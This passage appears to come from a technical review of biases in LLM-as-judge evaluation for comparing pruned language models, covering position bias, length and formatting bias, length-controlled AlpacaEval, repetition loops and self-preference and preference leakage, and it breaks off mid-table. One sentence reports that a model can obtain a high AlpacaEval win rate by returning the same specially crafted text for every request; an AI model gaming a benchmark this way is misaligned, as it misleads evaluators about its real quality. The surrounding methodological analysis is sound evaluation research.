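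Norman and colleagues found that MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed almost the same share of verdicts on MT-Bench when the order of the answers was swapped, at 18.1% and 18.9%. Qwen's verdicts hardly varied when the researchers repeated them, so nearly all its changes came from the swap. MiniMax had the lowest repeatability of the 17 judges, so noise probably explains more of its changes. Testing only repeatability would miss Qwen's sensitivity to order.

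Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured noise by repeating every judgment ten times at a temperature of 0. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 5%. Haiku still showed a strong position bias in *BayesJudge*. It chose the second summary in both orders on 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected the verdict, and the first summary in both orders on only one.

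In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari also repeated the judgments in both orders. Noise was similar in the two orders, and the same model won all ten runs in each. However, one of the two models was clearly stronger, so the pilot provides little evidence about models of similar quality.

A low temperature reduces noise but doesn't remove it. At a temperature of 1 in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. At 0, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the researcher shuffled the order between trials, these figures include some position effects as well as noise. Researchers should also switch off caching, because stored replies make the judge look perfectly repeatable.

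Repeating a judgment in one order can average out noise, but it leaves position bias in place. Wang and colleagues compared six judgments in a single order with three in each order on 80 questions. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 60.9% with a single order to 62.5% with both, and ChatGPT's rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to only one to three questions, but both judges improved.

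### What averaging both orders does

Suppose that position decides the verdict on a share c of the pairs, and that the pruned model wins a share q of the rest. Suppose also that the judge always picks the first answer when position decides. If the pruned model's answers come first, it wins all of those pairs, so its win rate is (1 − c)q + c. If they come second, it wins none of them, and its win rate is (1 − c)q. The average is

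average win rate = (1 − c)q + c/2

As an illustration, take c = 0.46, which is close to GPT-4's conflict rate for Vicuna and ChatGPT, and an invented q of 0.60. The pruned model would win 78.4% of comparisons when first and 32.4% when second. The average would be

0.54 × 0.60 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.554

or 55.4%. The formula still holds if the judge prefers the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Each of those pairs gives the model one win and one loss either way.

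Averaging removes the advantage that one model would get from its position, but it pulls the result towards 50%. Rearranging the formula shows by how much:

average win rate − 0.5 = (1 − c) × (q − 0.5)

In the illustration, a lead of 10 points shrinks to 5.4. Whether this is an error depends on the pairs where position decided the verdict. If the two answers in each of those pairs were about equally good, 55.4% is a fair summary of all the prompts and 60% would exaggerate the lead. If one model's answers were better and the judge didn't detect the difference, 55.4% may be too low. The conflict rate can't distinguish these cases, but having people label some of the conflicting pairs can.

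For judges that give a numerical preference, *AgentLens* (2026) separates the two effects for each pair. Let s(A, B) be the score with A first, positive if the judge prefers the first answer:

preference for A = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

preference for the first position = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

If the judge scores A 2 points ahead of B when A comes first and scores them equal when B comes first, A's average lead over the two orders is 1 point, and coming first adds 1 point to an answer's lead.

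### Ties, dropped pairs, random order and several judges

The same illustration gives different win rates depending on how the researcher handles order.

| Method | Pruned model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Pruned model always first | 78.4% |
| Pruned model always second | 32.4% |
| Average of both orders | 55.4% |
| Both orders, conflicts counted as ties | 55.4% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 60.0% |
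| One random order per pair | 55.4% on average |

Zheng and colleagues counted conflicts as ties, and this rule remains common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only if both orders agree. If a tie is worth half a win, the rule gives the same win rate as averaging the two verdicts whenever a conflict consists of one win and one loss. If the judge calls a win in one order and a tie in the other, averaging gives the model three quarters of a win, while the tie rule gives it half. In *PRIMEAPE*, about 16% of comparisons had verdicts that changed between orders without favouring the same position twice, presumably because one verdict was a tie.

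Soumik found that the effect of the tie rule depended on the dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 63.5% to 68.2%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so a tie always counts as a mistake. A win rate gives half credit for a tie, so the rule does less harm in a comparison of two models.

A better judge prompt can prevent many of the conflicts. Under the tie rule, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on MT-Bench were ties. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, the share fell to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

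Some evaluations drop the pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. The resulting win rate describes only the pairs on which the judge was consistent. It leaves out many of the prompts on which the two models did about equally well, so it makes the difference between them look larger. Anyone who drops the inconsistent pairs should report how many there were.

Random order requires only one judgment per pair, and on average it gives the same result as judging both orders. Putting each model first exactly half the time, as Deng and colleagues did, is better than tossing a coin for each pair, which risks an uneven split. But random order gives no conflict rate. A researcher with a limited budget can use random order for most pairs and judge a sample both ways to estimate it.

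Using several judges reduces position bias only if some favour the first answer and others the second. If most of them favour the first, a majority vote will too. Since GPT-5.4-mini's bias reversed between two collections of texts, a panel that is balanced on one set of prompts may not be on another. Several judges can reduce other errors, but each must still be given both orders or a balanced mix of them.

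### Why close answers are affected most

A slight preference for the first position can't rescue a terrible answer, but it can settle a choice between two similar ones. A simple model makes this precise. Let d be how much better the first answer seems to the judge, and b the advantage of coming first:

probability of choosing the first answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

If b = 0.5 and the answers seem equally good (d = 0), each wins 62% of the time when first and 38% when second, a difference of 24 points. If one answer is better by 3, it wins 97% of the time when first and 92% when second, a difference of 5 points, even though the advantage of coming first, b, is the same. *DIAL* (2026) builds on models of this kind to estimate the effect of order for several judges and correct for it, using a limited number of human comparisons.

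Experiments have found that LLM judges are less consistent when the two texts are closely matched. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Wang and colleagues found many conflicts between the two orders when GPT-4's scores for the answers differed by a point or less, and few when they differed by three or more. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 96% of the school-text pairs furthest apart in readability and 66% of the closest pairs.

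Brocai and Becker argue that conflicts on close pairs do little harm when ranking many items. Their most extreme example is Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, which was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs. The clear-cut pairs still contained enough information for its ranking of 200 texts to correlate at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of the pairs, had about the same correlation, 0.69.

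The argument is less reassuring for a comparison of two pruning methods. If both start from the same parent, reach the same size and use the same tuning data, many of their answers will probably be close in quality. A high conflict rate doesn't make the comparison worthless, because some prompts may still separate the models clearly, but fewer prompts then decide the result. Any remaining position bias also matters more when the true difference is small. If position decides one pair in ten and the judge always favours the first answer, putting one model first throughout adds 5 points to its win rate. DRPruning's win rates were all below 57%, so a bias of that size could have produced most of its lead if Deng and colleagues had not balanced the order.

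Conflicts also show where human labels would be most useful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each of the 80 pairs three times in each order, then replaced its verdict with the human majority on the 16 pairs where its verdicts varied most. Agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Some rise was certain because the replacements came from the same labels used to measure agreement, but the size of the rise means that GPT-4 had been wrong on about nine of those 16 pairs, compared with about 21 of the other 64.

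## Preference for long and formatted answers

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't remove length bias, because the same answer is longer in both orders. Many judges also prefer answers with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content in plain prose. Both tendencies matter for pruned models, because pruning can change how long a model's answers are and whether they end at all.

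### Measuring length bias

Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges for length bias using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded answer better than the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

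*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of test. A language model lengthens one of two answers without changing its meaning, and the researcher counts how often the judge's verdict stays the same. Anyone can run the test on a judge before using it.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked at how much longer a bad answer has to be before it misleads a judge. They grouped pairs from LLMBar, in which only one answer follows the instruction, by

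length ratio = length of the worse answer / length of the better answer

Length began to reduce the judge's accuracy once one answer was more than twice as long as the other. The judge was a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, so the threshold may be different for larger judges. The judge may also have preferred the long answers for reasons other than length, since they were not padded copies of the short ones. Two models with the same tuning may rarely differ this much in average length, but an answer that loops until it reaches the token limit can be more than twice as long as a normal one.

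Soumik measured length bias in five judges using 50 pairs of answers. A language model had expanded a short answer, without adding new facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. The measure is

length bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter

A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the longer answer scores 1. Another 25 pairs tested whether judges can recognise when length is useful. Each pair contained a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was the right choice. Style bias is the same kind of difference as length bias, but it compares an answer in Markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold type) with the same content in plain prose.

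| Judge | Length bias | Chose the full answer over the cut one | Style bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

The Llama and Gemini judges preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. Claude's score comes from a net difference of six pairs, so its apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. All five judges usually recognised a complete answer.

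The judge prompt also affects length bias. Soumik's longer prompt, which had reduced Claude's order conflicts, raised GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. Fixing one bias can therefore worsen another, so researchers should test the judge with the exact prompt they will use in the comparison.

Results also depend on the answers being judged. GPT-4o looks neutral in the table, but *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared judges' choices with human ones on questions that need long answers, and found signs that both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 prefer longer answers. If people have labelled some of the pairs in a comparison, the researcher can measure length bias directly on those pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that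 is right 85% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 15 percentage points.

### Formatting and tone

A preference for Markdown is a bias only if the formatting doesn't help readers. To check this, Soumik and a second person read 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs and the fifth, GPT-4o, in 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them. Two readers can give only a very rough estimate of human preference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is well above any plausible value.

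Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred Markdown on every mathematics question, but only slightly or not at all in creative writing. Layout may help with a calculation, so part of that preference could be reasonable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how much bad style and bad content lower a model's score. They took one model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, altered all of them in a single way, and measured how much of its original score the model lost.

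| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible, with the factual claims kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, penalised brevity almost five times as heavily as a factual error. It is a small model from 2024, and a current frontier judge would probably detect more of the errors. Compressing the answers may also have removed useful explanation along with the padding, even if it kept the facts.

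The same researchers had judges score answers on five criteria and overall. Across the models they tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that already prefers an answer may also give it a high style score. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed.

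Judges sometimes prefer mistakes that weak models tend to make. Park and colleagues describe requests to summarise a text that the user forgot to include. The model should point out that the text is missing, but weak models often invent one and summarise it. Judges tended to prefer these invented summaries. They also tended to prefer answers that continued a passage from the prompt instead of doing what the user had asked. If pruning makes a model more likely to make either mistake, a judge may favour the pruned model for it.

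Two models tuned on the same data learn a similar style, which reduces the problem, but the model more damaged by pruning may reproduce the layout less reliably. A researcher can convert both models' answers to plain text before judging, except for code or tables that the user asked for. If this changes the win rate much, formatting accounted for part of the original result.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

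AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the length of the answers easily changes the score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been had both models' answers been equally long. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of one of two outcomes. For model m, reference model b and instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

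logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh( (length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

where logistic(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), so that a sum of zero means a probability of 50%. The formula has three terms:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general advantage of the model over the reference.
- φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The length difference is divided by s, its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies between instructions). The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each additional word counts for less.
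- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the model's chance of winning.

The calculation takes three steps.

1. Fit the regression to all the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard together, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties and fit the other numbers separately for each model. A new model on the leaderboard then doesn't change the scores of the others.
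3. Set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predictions over all instructions.

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

As an invented example, suppose a pruned model and its rival answer 1,000 prompts. On 500 of them the two answers are equally long, and on the other 500 the pruned model's answer is 200 words longer. The standard deviation of the difference is 100 words, so the tanh part is tanh(0) = 0 for the first half and tanh(2) = 0.96 for the second. Leaving difficulty aside, suppose the regression gives −0.10 for the model term and 0.80 for φ. The predicted win rates are

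equal length: logistic(−0.10) = 47.5%

200 words longer: logistic(−0.10 + 0.80 × 0.96) = 66.1%

The raw win rate is the average of the two, 56.8%. Treating the answers in each of the 1,000 pairs as equally long gives a length-controlled win rate of 47.5%, a narrow loss.

A researcher comparing just two models on new prompts can't estimate a difficulty for every prompt, because there would be more unknowns than verdicts. The usual solution is to leave out the difficulty term, as in the example.

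Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by comparing win-rate rankings of 38 models with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 with raw win rates to 0.98 with controlled ones. This improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). The correction also made the score harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate was 41.9% with concise answers and 51.6% with detailed ones, a much narrower range than before.

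Correcting for length raised the win rate of an earlier version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the reference's, from 15.8% to 30.2%. The 38 models differed widely in quality, so the high correlation is weak evidence that corrected win rates can compare two small models of similar quality.

### When longer answers are better

The correction removes the effect of length without distinguishing padding from content, because the regression uses only the lengths and the verdicts. In the invented example, the pruned model won more often when its answers were longer, and the regression attributed this to length. Suppose the rival had left out half the steps on those 500 prompts and the pruned model had included them all. The lengths and verdicts would be the same, so the controlled win rate would still be 47.5%.

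*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) argues that judges mostly respond to the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with length. Three copies of GPT-4's answer pasted together lost to the single copy more often than they won. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. When GPT-4 was asked to cover all the relevant points, its answers beat its ordinary ones.

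"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compared raw and length-controlled win rates with human choices. GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval instructions under three different prompts, and each set of answers was judged against the model's ordinary answers.

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Human win rate | Raw win rate from the judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
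| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones, while the controlled rates differed from them by 7 to 24 points. For the third prompt, the correction produced a tie where humans had a clear preference.

This is strong evidence that length control can remove something people value, although people may favour long answers for bad reasons. The controlled win rate estimates which answers would be preferred if their lengths were equal, but the human raters saw answers of unequal length. A user who gets the concise answers also sees them at their actual length, so the raw win rate is closer to that user's experience.

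Hu and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared every answer with a reference from its own band. With this matching, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time, up from 10.8%, and the judge's win rate was within about one percentage point of the human win rate for all three prompts. So part of the original gap came from the length of the opponent's answers. The method needs a reference model that can write to a given length, which a small pruned model may not be able to do.

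The length-balanced win rate, which Dubois and colleagues also tested, is a simpler check for two fixed sets of answers. It averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. A model that wins 62% of the time when its answer is longer and 44% when it is shorter has a balanced win rate of 53%. If one model's answers are almost always longer, there will be too few prompts where they are shorter to give a reliable figure.

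### When the regression is wrong

Length control has a similar problem when one model's answers are almost always longer, because the regression then has to extrapolate to equal length from pairs whose lengths are far apart. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a reliable estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. It suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths.

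Correcting win rates for length does not remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one tuned Llama model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the length requested in the prompt changed. A difference that large could decide most comparisons of pruned models. Cheating is also possible. Researchers have shown that a model can get a high win rate on AlpacaEval by returning the same specially written text for every request.

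The most serious error for pruned models occurs when bad answers are also unusually long or short. Dubois and colleagues produced this error deliberately by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving whole only those that were much better than the reference's answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted wins at equal length. They then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

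### Pruned models that ramble, loop or don't stop

A pruned model can produce the same error by accident, because it may fail on the same prompts where its answers are unusually long or short. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) distinguishes models that finish an answer and then keep writing from models that break down into repeated or meaningless text before reaching an answer. Breakdowns became more common as the researchers pruned more. They could fix the extra writing by stopping the model as soon as it wrote a final answer in a box, but open-ended replies have no such marker.

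Shrestha and colleagues found an example of the first failure when they removed a single layer from a Mistral model. The pruned model produced rambling text after giving a valid answer, yet its scores on mathematics and code did not fall. A program that checks the result ignores the extra text, but an LLM judge reads it and may raise or lower the score because of it.

In a more extreme case, Khan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Strategies for Efficient Multimodal LLMs in Medical Contexts*, pruned a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about photographs of skin diseases. With ten of its 32 language layers removed and no recovery training, the model essentially lost the ability to produce the token that ends an answer. This finding comes from sample outputs, not from a measured rate. A judge that compared each answer with a reference scored the model 80 out of 100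 before pruning, 66 with four layers removed and 27 with ten removed.

Recovery training doesn't always prevent repetition. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned a Llama model in two ways, fine-tuned both versions on Alpaca, had them continue Wikipedia passages, and counted how often repeated phrases dominated the continuations.

| Model | Repetitive texts when sampling | Repetitive texts when always taking the likeliest token |
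|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned by width | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Pruned by depth | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The temperature can change a pruned model's result against its parent, even when both use the same setting. At a temperature of 0, the pruned models looped on nearly two thirds of the texts. Models seem to loop far less often when following instructions than when continuing open-ended text. A pruned, distilled and instruction-tuned Llama model looped on about 2% of requests when sampling.

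Lee and colleagues explain repetition loops by the probability of entering a loop and the probability of staying in it. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so a small change at the start can prevent a long loop. When they replaced two tokens at the start of a loop with other likely tokens, the unpruned model's repetition rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Pruning may raise both probabilities, since a damaged model can give too much weight to unsuitable words and too little to good alternatives.

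A win rate may not reveal that a model produces repetitive text. In one judged comparison, two versions of a pruned model each won 40.1% of the time and tied on the rest, although one produced repetitive text in 7.3% of cases and the other in 1.7%. Even if every repetitive text had lost, the difference in repetition would have changed the win rate by only about 3 points.

Pruned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, can also become wordier. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning increased the average length of the thinking on GSM8K from 386 tokens to 799, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the share of outputs cut off by the token limit rose by 13 points to 21.4%. A judge usually sees only the final answer, but long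 thinking can leave too few tokens for that answer. Other kinds of compression can have the opposite effect. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that storing weights with less precision shortened the answers of non-reasoning models.

Length control works as intended if a pruned model gives a sound answer and then rambles, and the judge rewards the extra text. It does harm if the extra text is a loop and the judge penalises it. Suppose a pruned model loops up to the token limit on 20% of prompts and wins 5% of those comparisons. On the remaining 80%, its answers are as long as the rival's and it wins half. Its raw win rate is

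0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

or 41%. The long answers are the ones that lose, so the regression concludes that length is a disadvantage. With the length difference set to zero, it predicts a win rate of about 50%, and the model's worst failure disappears from the result. A penalty on φ would reduce the error without removing it.

It is safer to remove looping answers before fitting the regression and then count them as losses. In this example, the controlled win rate on the other 80% of prompts is 50%, so the overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The same problem arises if a pruned model gives very short answers because it lacks the knowledge for full ones. This is harder to fix, because no simple rule separates incomplete answers from concise ones.

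### What to report

Reports should give the answer lengths of both models next to every win rate. They should include the median as well as the mean, because a few looping answers can raise the mean a great deal. Models often divide text into tokens differently, so counting words or characters is better than counting tokens.

*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets a good example by showing output length next to accuracy at each pruning level and marking the cases where the token limit cut off at least 20% of outputs.

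A repetition rate depends on how repetition is defined. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) counts an answer as looping if at least 80% of its four-word sequences are repeats. By that measure, one pruning method made a reasoning model loop on 96.8% of mathematics problems, while another method with the same pruning target did so on 2.2%. The 80% threshold can fail to flag an otherwise good answer that ends in a short loop. Lee and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires a single repeated phrase of 4 to 16 tokens to make up more than 30% of the text.

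A low repetition rate doesn't prove that the text is sound. When Zhang and colleagues progressively removed layers from a 36-layer Qwen3 model, repetition rose and the variety of word pairs fell until about 12 layers were gone. With further cuts, the text became so incoherent that loops no longer formed, and the measured repetition rate dropped sharply. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers.

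The raw and controlled win rates are most informative together, because a gap between them shows which comparisons to examine more closely. All the figures here except those in the first row come from the two invented examples.

| Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 56% | Length made little difference |
| 57% | 48% | Whether the pruned model's longer answers contain more or are only padded |
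| 41% | 50% | Whether the pruned model's longest answers are loops, or were cut off |

In the second case, a researcher can take about 50 prompts where the pruned model won with a much longer answer, and have people mark what the extra text adds. The raw win rate is the better summary of quality if most of the extra text is useful, and the controlled win rate is better if most of it is padding.

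## Judges that favour text related to their own

A judge may favour an answer because the judge wrote it or would have written something similar, a tendency called self-preference. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model trained on data from that judge or from a related model. Judges also tend to give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do.

In comparisons of pruned models, the judge rarely scores its own output, so a preference for its own text seldom decides the result. But researchers often tune or distil pruned models on text from a large model, then judge the results with a model related to the large one.

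### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections, then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, with each pair presented in both orders.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but the models' scores can be checked against each other. If one model gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than a second model's, the second model should give its own summary a 40% chance. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair rated its own summaries too highly.

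In a study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy, and the better a version recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but say the correlation doesn't prove it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply favour text they find predictable. They measured the bias against human votes from Chatbot Arena:

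bias = judge's agreement with people when people preferred its answer − agreement when people preferred the other answer

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, a bias of 0.52, was the largest of eight models. It is probably an overestimate, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the few it lost may include many close calls and careless votes, on which any judge would often disagree with them.

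To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer for six open models. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and most did so about equally whether or not they had written the answer. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested on the model with the largest bias.

If predictability is the cause, hiding the models' names won't help. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, confirmed this with newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers. For each answer, the researchers calculated

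rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

The measure slightly overstates the bias, because each of the other judges also ranks its own answer higher and so pushes the rest down. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places.

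### Whether the preference is deserved

A strong model often writes better answers, so if it judges fairly, it should often choose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by having 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks covered mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check which answers are correct.

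Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict made this less likely.

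Even choosing a wrong answer of one's own may not be favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's failed answer with another model's failed answer to the same question. They then calculated

excess = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

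Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On the news summaries from the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 even chose its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse ones. However, GPT-5 was used to identify the worse summaries, and it may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

The effect remained on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, where Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 4.9 points and Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points. Researchers compare pruned models on requests that are more like these than like mathematics problems.

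The study by Ansari and colleagues separates quality from bias by having all eight judges rank the same answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but this is not necessarily extreme favouritism, because the eight judges together also gave its answers the best average rank by a wide margin, and its rank bias was below average. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than the other judges do, but not which judges are right.

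*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers of about equal quality. Two other models scored each answer out of ten, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Among 20 judges, the more capable ones were often no less biased. Having judges compare the answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

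*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful estimate of this effect on win rates. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judged answers from all four families, but no model judged its own answers. Each family's win rate was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher with a judge from its own family than with the other three judges. The average difference was 6.7 points, which is larger than the lead in several of the comparisons of pruned models described earlier.

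Keeping the answers the same and changing the judge gave a bias of 7.6 points towards the judge's own family for both Qwen and Yi. Simply comparing how often a judge chooses its own family with how often it chooses the others gives misleading results. It gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen, mostly because Qwen's answers were better, while Yi, the weakest family, seemed to have no bias.

These judges are models from 2024, and more than half of their verdicts changed when the answers were reordered. Family bias also doesn't appear in every task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges being more lenient towards models from their own family.

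### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges whose writing had been used to train one of the competing models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then tuned a copy of the same base model on each set of answers, producing three "students" that differed only in their teacher. The teachers judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

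For each student, the researchers compared two win rates, one from its own teacher and one from its opponent's teacher:

leakage for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The result is then averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. When the two students are about equally good, the score is roughly the gap between a student's win rates under the two judges, in percentage points.

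| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when judging each other's students, perhaps because the two write in a similar style. The score also can't show which judge is biased, since the first two rows would still be high if Gemini alone had favoured its own students.

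The effect was weaker when the judge was related to the teacher than when it was the teacher itself. These scores are for students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, except in the second row, where the students' data came from models that had been trained on those teachers' answers.

| Who judged | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the training data | 23.6% |
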